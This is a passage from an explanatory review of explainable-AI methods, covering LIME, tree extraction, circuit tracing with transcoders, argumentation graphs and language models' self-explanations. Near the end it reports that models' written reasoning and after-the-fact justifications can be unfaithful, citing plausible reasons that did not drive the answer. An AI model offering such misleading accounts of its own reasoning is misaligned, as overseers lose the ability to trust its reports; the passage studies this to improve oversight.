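In symbols, LIME looks for

explanation(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

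L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f is the complex model, x is the input and G is a family of simple models. Each z is an altered copy of x, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts of x the copy keeps. D is a distance, and the kernel width σ sets how fast a copy's weight falls as it gets further from x. Ω penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any explanation with more than K parts and zero otherwise, which limits explanations to K parts. The reader usually sees the fitted weights, shown as bars or coloured words, so a LIME explanation is a surrogate that looks like a feature attribution.

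An approximate surrogate can be enough to expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that was 94% accurate at telling posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. LIME picked out words such as "Posting" and "Host", which belong to the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of this collection and would have failed on posts from elsewhere.

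The weights can mislead a reader who takes them at face value. The table below gives three linear fits to the toy model's probabilities for the patient with all three signs. The fits differ only in which altered patients the program used alongside the original one.

| Altered patients in the fit | Tongue bite | Confusion | Pallor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three with one sign removed | +0.74 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
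| The three with two signs removed | +0.60 | +0.27 | −0.30 |
| All seven, with equal weight | +0.62 | +0.18 | −0.24 |

A designer who showed only the two largest weights would show tongue bite and confusion for the first fit, and tongue bite and pallor for the other two. All three fits are arithmetically correct. The model's probability flattens out near 0 and 1, so no single straight line describes it, and the slope depends on where one measures. A very small σ would give the first row, and a very large σ would give the third. The third fit also puts the patient with only confusion at 0.49, just below the threshold, so it misclassifies the same patient as the one-line rule.

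A program can try every combination of three signs, but thirty signs have more than a billion combinations, so the program tries a random sample instead. Each new sample gives somewhat different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users of LIME overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues had thought the method fairly robust to sampling noise because copies far from the original count for little.

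Ribeiro and colleagues also cautioned about two other limits. If a model is strongly curved even close to the input, no straight line will represent it faithfully. The parts of the input chosen for the explanation may also be unable to express what the model does. For example, a model that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to a tint across the whole picture, so removing patches one by one won't reveal the tint's effect. They suggested measuring how well the line fits the altered copies of the input and showing users the result.

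### Repairs to LIME

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) introduces HF-LIME, which draws its points inside a ball around the input, whereas LIME draws them from the whole space and gives the distant ones less weight. HF-LIME also replaces LIME's straight line with one that can bend at several places. Across five tabular datasets and three types of model, its error was 64.8% lower than LIME's on average. LEMON, an earlier method that improves the sampling but keeps the straight line, had already cut LIME's error by 47.03%, so most of the gain came from choosing better points. Letting the line bend cut the remaining error by 32.03%.

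In tests on a wine dataset, LIME's error depended heavily on the width of the neighbourhood. With a neural network and LIME's default kernel width, the typical error was 0.499 for LIME, 0.273 for LEMON and 0.202 for HF-LIME. Because the models predict a probability, an error of 0.499 makes LIME's linear approximation close to useless in that case. At a much smaller width of 0.1, LIME's error was 0.064, lower than HF-LIME's at the default. Shrestha and colleagues argue that the default is too wide to count as local. However, an explanation fitted to a narrower neighbourhood covers only small changes to the input. The comparison also favours LEMON and HF-LIME, because the test points came from the region where those two methods draw their training points.

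In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) list 13 earlier variants of LIME and add another. They grow an ordinary decision tree around the input, soften its yes-or-no cuts, and then adjust all the cuts together to match the complex model more closely. They report that this gives consistently higher fidelity than the usual surrogates but takes more computation.

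They also define a stability score. A program explains the same input repeatedly with fresh samples and averages the cosine similarity between the resulting lists of weights, where 1 means that the lists are proportional to each other. The first two fits in the toy table would get 0.93 even though pallor's weight more than quadrupled from one to the other, because the large, steady weight on the tongue bite dominates the score. One of the listed variants, DLIME, removes the randomness from the sampling and so gives the same explanation every time. A fixed sample can still miss things, as a random one can, and Bouyahia and Kalogeratos note that DLIME may overlook subtle patterns.

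### One tree identical to the ensemble

For tree ensembles there is a way to have no disagreements at all. Every question in an ensemble cuts the space of possible inputs at some threshold, and together the cuts divide it into boxes. Within a box the ensemble's vote can't change. Vidal and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds the smallest single tree with the ensemble's output in every box, solving small regions first and combining them into larger ones. For the toy model there are eight boxes and the smallest exact tree has four endpoints, or leaves:

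```
tongue bite?
  yes: seizure
  no:  confusion?
         no:  not a seizure
         yes: pallor?
                yes: not a seizure
                no:  seizure
```

Vidal and colleagues prove that finding the smallest single tree that exactly reproduces a tree ensemble is NP-hard, and in their tests the running time grew exponentially with the number of features. They used six datasets and small forests of ten trees, averaging 51.2 leaves per forest. The exact trees averaged 567.0 leaves when the algorithm minimised depth and 227.1 when it minimised leaves. Results varied widely between datasets. For breast cancer detection, forests averaging 61.1 leaves became trees averaging 890.1 even when the algorithm minimised leaves, and the search took about 23 minutes. On another dataset, the average fell from 42.6 leaves to 11.9.

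Much of an exact tree covers inputs that never appear in the training data, including impossible ones such as pregnant men. When Vidal and colleagues pruned every split that had training examples on only one side, the average number of leaves fell to 32.8, while accuracy fell only from 80.4% to 80.3%. But a pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest. The two can disagree on a new patient who falls in a region the training data missed, much as the one-line rule and the toy model do.

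Such an exact tree reproduces the ensemble's class but not its probability. The toy tree gives "seizure" both to a patient at 0.99 and to one at 0.62. In *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026) preserve both class and probability by keeping the ensemble and rewriting each of its trees in the smallest form with identical outputs. This removed more than 15% of the leaves for many shallow ensembles built with the AdaBoost method. The reduction lowers the computation needed to run the ensemble and makes it easier to check by computer, but it does little for a human reader, because cutting 32,000 rules by 15% still leaves 27,200.

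### Replacement models inside a language model

TREPAN and LIME use only a model's inputs and outputs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a surrogate that also imitates a language model's intermediate steps. In a transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and blocks of artificial neurons called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process that information. A single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated concepts, so examining neurons one by one explains little.

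Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained a substitute for the model's MLP blocks called a cross-layer transcoder. It has far more units than the model has neurons, and only a few are active at a time, which makes it easier for people to work out what each unit represents by reading the texts that activate it most. The team calls these units "features", meaning concepts inside the model rather than inputs to it. Each unit reads information at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. Training minimises the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLPs' output, plus a penalty for unit activity.

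The team calls the model with all its MLPs replaced by the transcoder a replacement model. The largest one for an 18-layer test model had 10 million units, with about 88 active for each token. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The team had excluded easy prompts by keeping only those where the original was right but less than 80% confident. Reaching 50% agreement is harder here than in the toy model, because a language model chooses among thousands of tokens, but it is still too low for the replacement to stand in for the original in general.

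The team therefore built a local version that covers a single prompt. They froze the attention patterns at their values in the original model, froze the factors that rescale activity between layers, and added an error term wherever the transcoder's output differed from the original. The local version's outputs then match the original model's exactly, and the direct effects of the units on each other add together, so a program can draw them as a graph. For example, the model continued "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph showed paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to units that promote their first letters, and from there to units that promote "DAG".

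The exact match comes from the error terms, so it isn't evidence that the explanation is right. Suppose we added a correction to the rule about tongue bites that applied whenever a patient had only confusion. The rule would then match the toy model in all eight cases, but it wouldn't explain why the model's output for that patient was "seizure". In the language model's case, error terms sometimes make up much of the explanation. When someone asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error term, and the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

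Freezing attention hides other steps. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the model picked option B, 1945. The graph showed that a unit marking the correct option was active at B, but not how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that happened through attention. The graphs also need heavy trimming to be readable. The default settings remove about nine-tenths of the nodes and lose about a fifth of the behaviour the graph accounts for.

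To test the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues switched off units in the original model and measured the effect on others. The graphs' estimates of influence correlated at 0.72 with the measured effects. The team also found that disturbances had similar effects in the local replacement and the original one layer later, but the effects diverged over further layers. A graph can therefore suggest reasonable hypotheses about a few neighbouring steps, but it is poorly suited to predicting what a change early in the model will do at the end.

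### The same output by a shorter route

A transcoder trained to imitate a model can reproduce its results by the wrong method, just as two programs can sort a list correctly with different algorithms. Chris Olah of Anthropic makes this comparison in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), which he describes as very preliminary work. He trained a transcoder to imitate a model that computes absolute values, with a single data point making up 5% of the training examples. The transcoder developed a unit just for that point, although the original model treated it like any other.

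*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, found a more systematic fault. A cross-layer transcoder trained on a small logical model whose true circuit was known turned a circuit with several steps into a sum of single steps, even though its explanation still matched the model's behaviour.

In the seizure example, suppose a network first computes whether the patient has confusion without pallor, and then outputs "seizure" if that is true or if there is a tongue bite. A replacement could skip the intermediate step and have one unit for each combination of signs that leads to "seizure". It would be right for all eight patients. But a researcher who wanted to know what the network would do with "confusion without pallor" switched off couldn't test this on the replacement, because it has no such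 unit.

The paper attributes the incentive to common penalties on activity, and the formula that Ameisen and colleagues used shows how it can arise. The penalty for an active unit depends on the length of a single vector containing everything the unit writes to later layers. A unit that writes with equal strength to four layers has a vector twice as long as a unit that writes to one, so a single unit writing to several layers incurs a smaller penalty than a separate unit in each.

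Ameisen and colleagues had noticed the risk. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen units, which the cross-layer version merged into the first layer. The per-layer version also showed Copenhagen and Denmark units reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph couldn't show. The cross-layer graph is shorter and much easier to read. Merging the seven units loses little if they merely repeat each other, but it gives a false account if later ones compute something new.

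The evidence from real language models is preliminary. The 2026 paper reports that the two kinds of transcoder sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. At least one account must be misleading in those cases, but nobody can tell which because the true circuits are unknown. Olah suggests training transcoders to match both a layer's output and how that output responds to small changes in the layer's input. In his toy example, this removed the memorised unit.

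### Building an interpretable model in the first place

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against using surrogates for decisions such as bail or medical treatment. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes, because a perfectly faithful one would make the original model unnecessary. If a surrogate matches the model's predictions 90% of the time, a reader can't tell whether a given case is in the other 10%, and so can't trust the explanation or the model.

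A program can run the surrogate and the model on the same patient and warn the reader when their outputs differ. This check would detect the error for the toy patient with only confusion, though it would leave that patient with no explanation. It can't detect a surrogate that gives the right output for the wrong reason, which Rudin considers the more important problem. Suppose blood on the collar accompanied every bitten tongue. The rule "If blood on the collar, then seizure" would match the toy model for seven patients in eight, even though the toy model has no input for blood.

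Rudin's real example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to it, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin answers that COMPAS seems not to be linear and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. A surrogate that imitates COMPAS accurately could still give the explanation that someone is likely to be arrested because they are black. This would mislead a judge about how COMPAS works, though it wouldn't settle whether COMPAS is fair.

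Rudin's alternative is a model that people can read directly. A program called CORELS produced three if-then rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, that predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of those, more than half of all forms contain an error. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and being able to read the models helped the team find faults in the data. She concludes that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for structured data with meaningful features.

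The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability does exist in some cases. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* compares two models that predict household income from a survey with 4,000 respondents and 15,000 variables. A single readable tree explained 28% of the variation in income, while an ensemble explained 55%. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, likewise find that single trees are rarely competitive on complex tasks. Rudin could fairly object that a tree is only one kind of interpretable model and that 15,000 raw variables are not the carefully prepared data she had in mind. McTavish and colleagues, who include Rudin, say that simple models are most likely to match complex ones in accuracy when many different models perform almost equally well on a dataset, which Vidal and Ferry report is often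 the case. A hospital or court can look for an accurate simple model before it accepts an opaque one, and the effort this takes is small compared with the harm a wrong decision can do.

The case against surrogates is weaker when the reader is a developer. The LIME explanations of the atheism classifier didn't have to be exact, because they led people to check the data, which confirmed the fault. Rudin also objects to using surrogates for troubleshooting, since developers then have two models that may be wrong. But a developer can check an explanation and discard it if it's wrong, which a defendant usually can't do.

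A surrogate can also replace the model it was built to explain. TREPAN's tree for heart disease was 81.8% accurate, compared with 71.0% for the tree that C4.5 built from the data and 84.5% for the network. A clinic that used the extracted tree instead of the network would lose 2.7 percentage points of accuracy, but fidelity to the network would no longer matter because the tree would make the predictions. This fits Rudin's view that opaque models can be useful steps toward an interpretable one.

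Her proposal is hard to apply to language models because nobody has a short list of rules that could replace one. Vidal and Ferry regard post hoc explanation as particularly important where transparency by design is infeasible, but warn that it can mislead. Developers who want to know how a language model reaches its outputs have to rely on partial substitutes, such as transcoders, and test each claimed step by intervening in the original model.

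## How explanations are built as arguments for and against

The toy patient's three arguments each counted for or against a seizure, but none was assigned a strength. Some methods only produce a sentence that lists reasons. Others calculate how strong each argument is, and for some neural networks this calculation exactly matches the network's own.

### Filling in a template

The simplest method takes features that another program picked out and puts them into a fixed sentence. The patients in the study by Liedeker and colleagues had one of three diagnoses: an epileptic seizure, a syncope, or a psychogenic seizure, which resembles an epileptic one but has a psychological cause. Besides the "because" sentence, the researchers wrote two templates. The counterfactual template has the form "if A and B, the diagnosis would most likely be Y", and a program finds A and B by searching for changes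 that would alter the output. The exclusion template has the form "because C and D, Y can most likely be ruled out". The system filled in both templates twice per patient, once for each rejected diagnosis.

One patient had stood up, felt weak on the way to the toilet and blacked out. The "because" sentence described syncope (fainting) as very likely, since the episodes happened only while the patient was standing or walking and lying down could relieve them. The exclusion sentence ruled out an epileptic seizure because the episodes had no clear provoking factors and the EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, showed no patterns specific to epilepsy. The researchers included the exclusion template because doctors often reach a diagnosis by elimination, but the physicians who rated the sentences found the "because" version more plausible.

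All three templates favor the model's own diagnosis. The "because" sentence supports it, the exclusion sentence gives reasons against other diagnoses, and the counterfactual sentence lists what would have to be different for the diagnosis to change. None has a slot for evidence against the diagnosis, though some older systems did include it. Liedeker and colleagues describe StAR, a toxicology program that could list arguments for and against a compound being carcinogenic even when no statistics were available.

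### Attacks, supports and strengths

A list of arguments on both sides doesn't settle which side wins. Computational argumentation, a branch of logic-based AI, supplies rules for this. The field goes back to a 1995 paper by Phan Minh Dung, in which arguments have no content at all and the only thing that matters is which ones attack which. Consider three arguments about a new patient:

- A: The patient bit their tongue, so this was a seizure.
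- B: The patient bit it when their chin hit the floor.
- C: The patient was lying in bed and never fell.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. One standard procedure accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack, and repeats. It accepts C, rejects B and then accepts A, so C defends A without adding any evidence of a seizure. If two arguments attack only each other, as "seizure" and "faint" might, the procedure accepts neither.

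Later frameworks added support as a second relation. "There was blood on the pillow" would support A directly. *A Little of That Human Touch* (Rago, 2024) cites user studies in which people treated support as different from defence, so the extra relation seems to match how people reason.

Accepting or rejecting arguments is too crude to explain a probability of 0.92. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before accounting for other arguments. It calculates a final strength from the base score and the strengths of the argument's supporters and attackers. Researchers have proposed several rules for this calculation, and the choice of rule can determine the outcome.

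### The toy model as an argument graph

Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, showed that a multilayer perceptron, whose neurons form successive layers, is already such a framework. Each neuron is an argument. A connection with a positive weight is a support, and one with a negative weight is an attack. For neurons that use the same formula as the toy model to convert a score into a number between 0 and 1, the strength of an argument is

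strength = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = ln(base score / (1 − base score)) + Σ weight × strength of each supporter or attacker

The toy model is a single-neuron network. Its starting value of −1 gives the argument "seizure" a base score of 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 0.27. Each sign is an argument with strength 1 if present and 0 if absent, so absent signs have no effect.

| Arguments included | z | Strength of "seizure" |
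|---|---|---|
| None (base score) | −1 | 0.27 |
| Support from tongue bite | 3 | 0.95 |
| Support from confusion as well | 4.5 | 0.99 |
| Attack from pallor as well | 2.5 | 0.92 |

The final strength of 0.92 is the model's own output. Removing the attack from pallor raises it to 0.99, as switching off pallor did in the sealed model. The base score of 0.27 is the model's output for a patient with none of the signs, not the share of patients who have seizures.

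A different rule can reverse the result. DF-QuAD, a common rule, uses no weights on the connections. Potyka points out that under DF-QuAD, an argument with one supporter and one attacker, both at full strength, stays at its base score whatever other arguments there are. "Seizure" would therefore stay at 0.27, and the output would be "not a seizure". A reader who sees three labelled boxes and arrows can't tell which rule produced the answer.

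Potyka also checked the network rule against 14 properties that researchers want such rules to have. For example, a supporter and an attacker of equal strength should cancel out, and losing a supporter should never make an argument stronger. The rule satisfies all 14, except for arguments with a base score of exactly 0 or 1, whose strength can never change. In graphs with loops, the strengths may cycle forever instead of settling, but a multilayer perceptron has no loops.

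### Why an exact translation can be unreadable

An exact translation of a neural network into arguments is as large as the network itself. A network with 30 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and one output becomes a graph with 13,100 supports and attacks. Potyka concedes that the size and density of such networks still make them difficult to understand. The hidden neurons also have no names, and "neuron 37 attacks neuron 112" explains very little. Rago describes a partial remedy for a text classifier, in which a user selects a filter and sees the words that activated it. One filter that attacked the label "Business" responded to roughly military terms, but a person had to infer this from the words.

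*SpArX* (2023) makes the network smaller before translating it. It groups neurons in the same layer that respond similarly across the data and merges each group into one neuron, which gets the average of the group's incoming weights and the sum of its outgoing weights. For example, two neurons with activations of 0.80 and 0.84 and outgoing weights of 1.5 and 0.5 together contribute 1.62 to the next layer. The merged neuron, with an activation of about 0.82 and an outgoing weight of 2, contributes about 1.64. Reducing each hidden layer from 100 neurons to 10 would cut the 13,100 relations to 410.

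The smaller network is a surrogate, so, like a transcoder, it can match the original's outputs through different internal steps. Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, argue that merging all the layers at once lets errors build up in deep networks. They instead merge one layer at a time, recalculating the activations before each new merge. In a network with 20 hidden layers trained on breast cancer data, this reduced the error in the outputs by about a fifth, but the mismatch in the hidden neurons' activity by only 6%.

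Peacock, Mansi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, tested whether merging changes which arguments matter. On four datasets, they compared each argument's influence on the output before and after merging. The two sets of scores correlated strongly, usually at 0.9 or more, and the researchers conclude that the explanations are generally well preserved. That conclusion seems generous for readers who see only the most influential arguments. When the method removed half the neurons, between 64% and 73% of the top ten arguments stayed in the top ten. At 90% removal, about half did on three of the datasets. Scores for individual supports and attacks were preserved less well, even though those tests used tiny networks with at most ten neurons per layer. This is a serious weakness, because supports and attacks are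 what an argument graph adds to a list of important features.

### Why this answer and not another

Researchers have recently asked narrower questions about argument graphs than why a single argument has a given strength. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, explain the difference in strength between two competing conclusions. In their example, a classifier labels a striped herbivore as a zebra, horse or tiger. Every argument has a base score of 0.5, and strengths are calculated with DF-QuAD. Stripes and being a herbivore both support "zebra", which reaches 0.875. "Horse" and "tiger" each have one supporter and one attacker, so they stay at 0.5. A user who asks why the answer is zebra and not horse needs to be told about the stripes, but one who asks why it is not tiger needs to be told that the animal is a herbivore.

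One way to calculate this is to remove an argument and see how much the gap changes. Without stripes, "zebra" and "horse" would both have a strength of 0.75, so stripes account for the whole gap of 0.375. Without "herbivore", the gap would grow to 0.5, so that argument's score is −0.125. The score is negative because being a herbivore supports both animals but adds 0.25 to "horse" and only 0.125 to "zebra", which already has the support of the stripes.

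In *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain a result by looking for changes that would reverse it. In their example, a bank rejects a loan because "reject" ends up stronger than "accept". A program then searches for small changes to the initial strengths of other arguments that would make "accept" stronger than "reject".

The toy patient example shows why it matters which arguments the program may change. Doubts about the confusion can't reverse the output, because the score would still be 1 without it. Doubts about the tongue bite can, if they lower that argument's strength from 1 to below 0.375. A smaller change, lowering the base score of "seizure" from 0.27 to just under 0.03, would also reverse the output, but no patient could argue for it because the base score is a setting of the model, not a fact about the patient. Kampik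 and colleagues therefore have the designer specify which arguments are open to change. Their search often found a suitable change on small layered graphs, but in some settings one is not guaranteed to exist.

### The case for arguments as a format

Much of the case for explanations built as arguments rests on how people explain things to each other. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) lists four properties of everyday explanations: they are contrastive (they explain why one thing happened and not another), selective (they give a few causes out of many), interactive (the listener can ask more) and causal. An argument graph suits the first three fairly well. The zebra example shows how a contrast picks out the relevant reason, and a listener's follow-up question can become a new attack that needs an answer.

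Rago also cites the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argued in 2011 that people reason mainly to find arguments that will convince others and to judge the arguments others give them. If they are right, readers should find it natural to weigh an explanation set out as arguments. This is an inference from how people talk to each other to how they read a machine's output, and Rago says that user studies still need to confirm the supposed advantages.

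More practically, people can contest a specific argument behind a decision. The patient who might lose a driving licence could reply that they bit their tongue in the fall. That reply attacks one argument, and the system can recalculate the strength of "seizure" with it included. A heatmap doesn't give the patient a specific argument to dispute. Rago and Francesca Toni, who have co-written much of this research, see argumentation as a natural basis for contestable AI. Rago notes that EU data protection law already gives people a right to contest some automated decisions.

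The Monopoly case shows how giving a reason can reveal a disagreement. The system's exclusion sentence relied on the absence of clear provoking factors, while one physician listed "provoking factors" among the reasons for diagnosing a syncope. Two people could discuss whether standing up counts as a provoking factor. But if they decided that the physician was right, correcting the sentence would not correct the diagnosis. Contesting an argument changes the decision only if the system uses that argument to decide, or if someone with authority to overrule the system listens.

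### Evidence without a recommendation

Designers of a system that can show both sides must decide whether it should also recommend an option. Miller argues that for many important decisions it should not. He compares two friends: Bluster, who always gives an opinion and then defends it, and Prudence, who asks what you are thinking of doing and gives evidence for and against it. Miller considers current explainable AI to be like Bluster, even when it offers contrasts, because it explains only why the recommended option is better than the others. He calls such explanations persuasive, and they don't help a person who doubts the recommendation build the case for an alternative.

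He proposes "evaluative AI", in which the person chooses a hypothesis and the system provides evidence for and against it. In a mock-up for diagnosing skin lesions, the system highlights three of seven possible diagnoses without ranking them. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, sees that the lesion's colour, its position on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis. Its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then do the same for melanoma. The system still has some influence on the diagnosis, since a doctor may never look at the four options it didn't highlight.

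Miller bases the design on research into how experts decide. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A tool that recommends an answer and lists only supporting evidence makes that search harder.

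Putting sizes on the evidence requires a method. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) uses weight of evidence, which compares how likely a finding is if the hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false:

weight = ln( P(finding | hypothesis) / P(finding | not the hypothesis) )

A bite on the side of the tongue has 33% sensitivity and 96% specificity for epilepsy, so finding one has a weight of ln(0.33 / 0.04) ≈ 2.1 in favour of epilepsy. Finding no bite has a weight of ln(0.67 / 0.96) ≈ −0.4, which is only weak evidence against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the same method to images of skin lesions.

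In two experiments, *From Evidence to Decision* found that people made more accurate decisions when they saw evidence for and against than when they saw a recommendation with an explanation. They also relied less on wrong outputs, though they ignored correct ones slightly more often. The evidence also needs to be presented clearly; *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) added written descriptions because people had not understood an earlier display well.

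Miller acknowledges that the approach demands more thought from users, and that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence as well. It suits high-stakes decisions that someone has time to consider, but is poorly suited to decisions made in bulk. When Miller described Bluster and Prudence at a talk, all but three of more than 100 listeners preferred Prudence. However, he also reports experiments in which the designs that made people think before seeing a recommendation reduced over-reliance but were the least popular. People may like Prudence less when they use it at work than when they hear it described.

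Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose building such systems on argument graphs. Unlike weight of evidence, a graph can show how one piece of evidence undermines another. In their invented medical example, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, which in turn support or attack treatments. The graph gives antivirals and antibiotics a strength of 0.40 each and a bronchodilator 0.31. Yin and colleagues call this ranking the system's preferences, not a decision, but a busy doctor may not see the difference. Miller had warned in the earlier paper that showing probabilities could make people fixate on the most likely option, as a recommendation does. The unranked highlights in the skin-lesion mock-up avoid this problem better.

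### Persuasive arguments that don't match the model

Arguments, like other explanations, can be plausible without being faithful. Mercier and Sperber's theory makes this more worrying, since a format that suits human reasoning is also good for persuading people. An explanation that includes objections can still mislead. For example, an explanation of the toy model's output might list the tongue bite and confusion in favour of a seizure, and the patient's age against it. The objection would make the explanation look balanced and honest, even though the model has no input for age and the real objection, the pallor, is missing.

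How far a reader can trust the arguments depends on where they come from. Čyras, Rago and colleagues (2021) separate three cases in *Argumentative XAI*. Some systems use arguments to reach their outputs. Others do not, but can be translated exactly into an argument graph, as Potyka's networks can. For the rest, including networks with merged neurons, the graph is only an approximation. Templates filled with LIME's features are no more exact than these approximations, even before anyone replaces those features with ones that experts prefer.

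Yin, Miller and colleagues write that explanations of systems built from arguments are faithful "by definition". This is true of the calculation, since the supports and attacks shown are the ones that produced the strengths. But the arguments can still be false, and the explanation covers only the part of the system that uses them. If a language model writes the arguments and assigns their base scores, the graph shows exactly how a base score of 0.8 affected the result, but not why the model produced that score. Yin, Miller and colleagues suggest that users can catch invented evidence by contesting it, but users have to know enough to notice it.

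In a post hoc explanation, someone can at least test the labels. If pallor attacks "seizure", then removing it should raise the output, and in the toy model it does. Removing the patient's age would change nothing, which would show that the objection based on age is false. Yin, Potyka and colleagues show that, in explanations of why one conclusion is stronger than another, scores based on removal always agree with this test, but scores based on gradients or Shapley values can have the wrong sign. A developer can run the test on thousands of cases before release, but a patient usually can't run it on the explanation they are given.

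## How written explanations are produced

A template such as "because A and B, this was most likely Y" can only name features that another program has supplied, but systems that compose their own sentences aren't limited in this way. A developer can train a model on explanations people wrote, ask a language model to explain its own answer, have a language model turn attribution scores into a narrative, or train one to describe another model's internal activity. The resulting texts may look alike, but each method relates the text to the model's computation differently.

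### Training on reasons that people wrote

For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected human-written reasons for the answers to a standard language task. A model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). In one pair, the first sentence is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the second is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The correct label is contradiction, and a crowd worker wrote, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

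The dataset covers about 570,000 pairs. The workers saw the correct label before they wrote, so their explanations justify right answers. None of these explanations describes how a model reached an answer, and a model trained on them learns to write what a person would have written.

Camburu and colleagues tried producing the label and the explanation in two orders. In the first, a classifier picks the label, and a second component then writes an explanation from that label and the numerical summary of the two sentences that the classifier used. In the second, one network writes the explanation and another assigns the label from that explanation alone. The researchers graded explanations for 100 test pairs by hand.

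| Design | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label first | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explanation first | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| Explanation first, with attention | 81.7% | 64.3% |

Writing the explanation before the label lowered accuracy by about two points but produced better explanations. Some of that improvement comes from the researchers selecting the final label-first version based on its labels and the others based on their explanations.

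The order also affects how closely the explanation is tied to the label. When the label comes first, the writing component need not use the evidence that the classifier used. When the explanation comes first, the label depends on it, but possibly only on its phrasing. A network could recover the label from a human explanation alone 96.8% of the time, and the wording often gives the label away ("implies" for entailment, "does not imply" for neutral). A network could therefore settle on a label by some shortcut and then write a sentence with the matching phrasing. Shortcuts don't easily produce correct explanations, though. A model that saw only the second sentence of each pair got 66 out of 100 labels right, but only about 7 out of 100 explanations.

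Scoring such text automatically is hard. On a common measure of word overlap, the label-first model's explanations matched the human ones about as well as the human ones matched each other, but barely a third of the model's were correct. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) calls e-SNLI the first significant step toward explainable systems for this task, but says its automated evaluation is unreliable and that researchers usually check 50 to 100 explanations by hand.

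### A language model's own account

Current language models will give reasons on request, without a special dataset. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-explanation and adds that the term doesn't imply any privileged access to the model's internal state.

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text so far. Reasoning written before the answer, known as a chain of thought, is part of the input to the answer and can change it. A justification requested afterwards can't affect the answer, which has already been written. The model only needs a good guess about why someone would give that answer. Suppose a language model labels our toy patient's case "seizure" because the notes carry the letterhead of an epilepsy clinic. If asked why, it could cite the bitten tongue, which is a textbook sign of a seizure.

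Reasoning written before an answer can have the same fault, because it doesn't always influence the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) cites experiments in which the answer often stayed the same after researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* describes models that keep writing reasoning when their internal activity already reveals the final answer. Stopping them early saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. Written reasoning may also be becoming less important. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

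Developers can try to train models to explain their own behaviour better. Karvonen and colleagues search for odd outputs, edit the prompt and run it again. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misread a short function, randomNum(max, min). It gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the function returns 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters a and b. "The parameter names misled me" would be a good self-explanation, because anyone can test it by changing the names. Training models on yes-or-no questions about such edits made them better at predicting their own behaviour, even in settings that the training had not covered. Training them to write out the cause gave weaker and mixed results. That shortfall matters because a yes-or-no answer can only confirm a cause that someone already suspects.

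### Narratives written from attribution scores

A language model can also write explanations of another model's output. It receives a table of feature attributions or an image of a chart and turns it into a paragraph. This explanation does start from a calculation, but the language model can add errors of its own.

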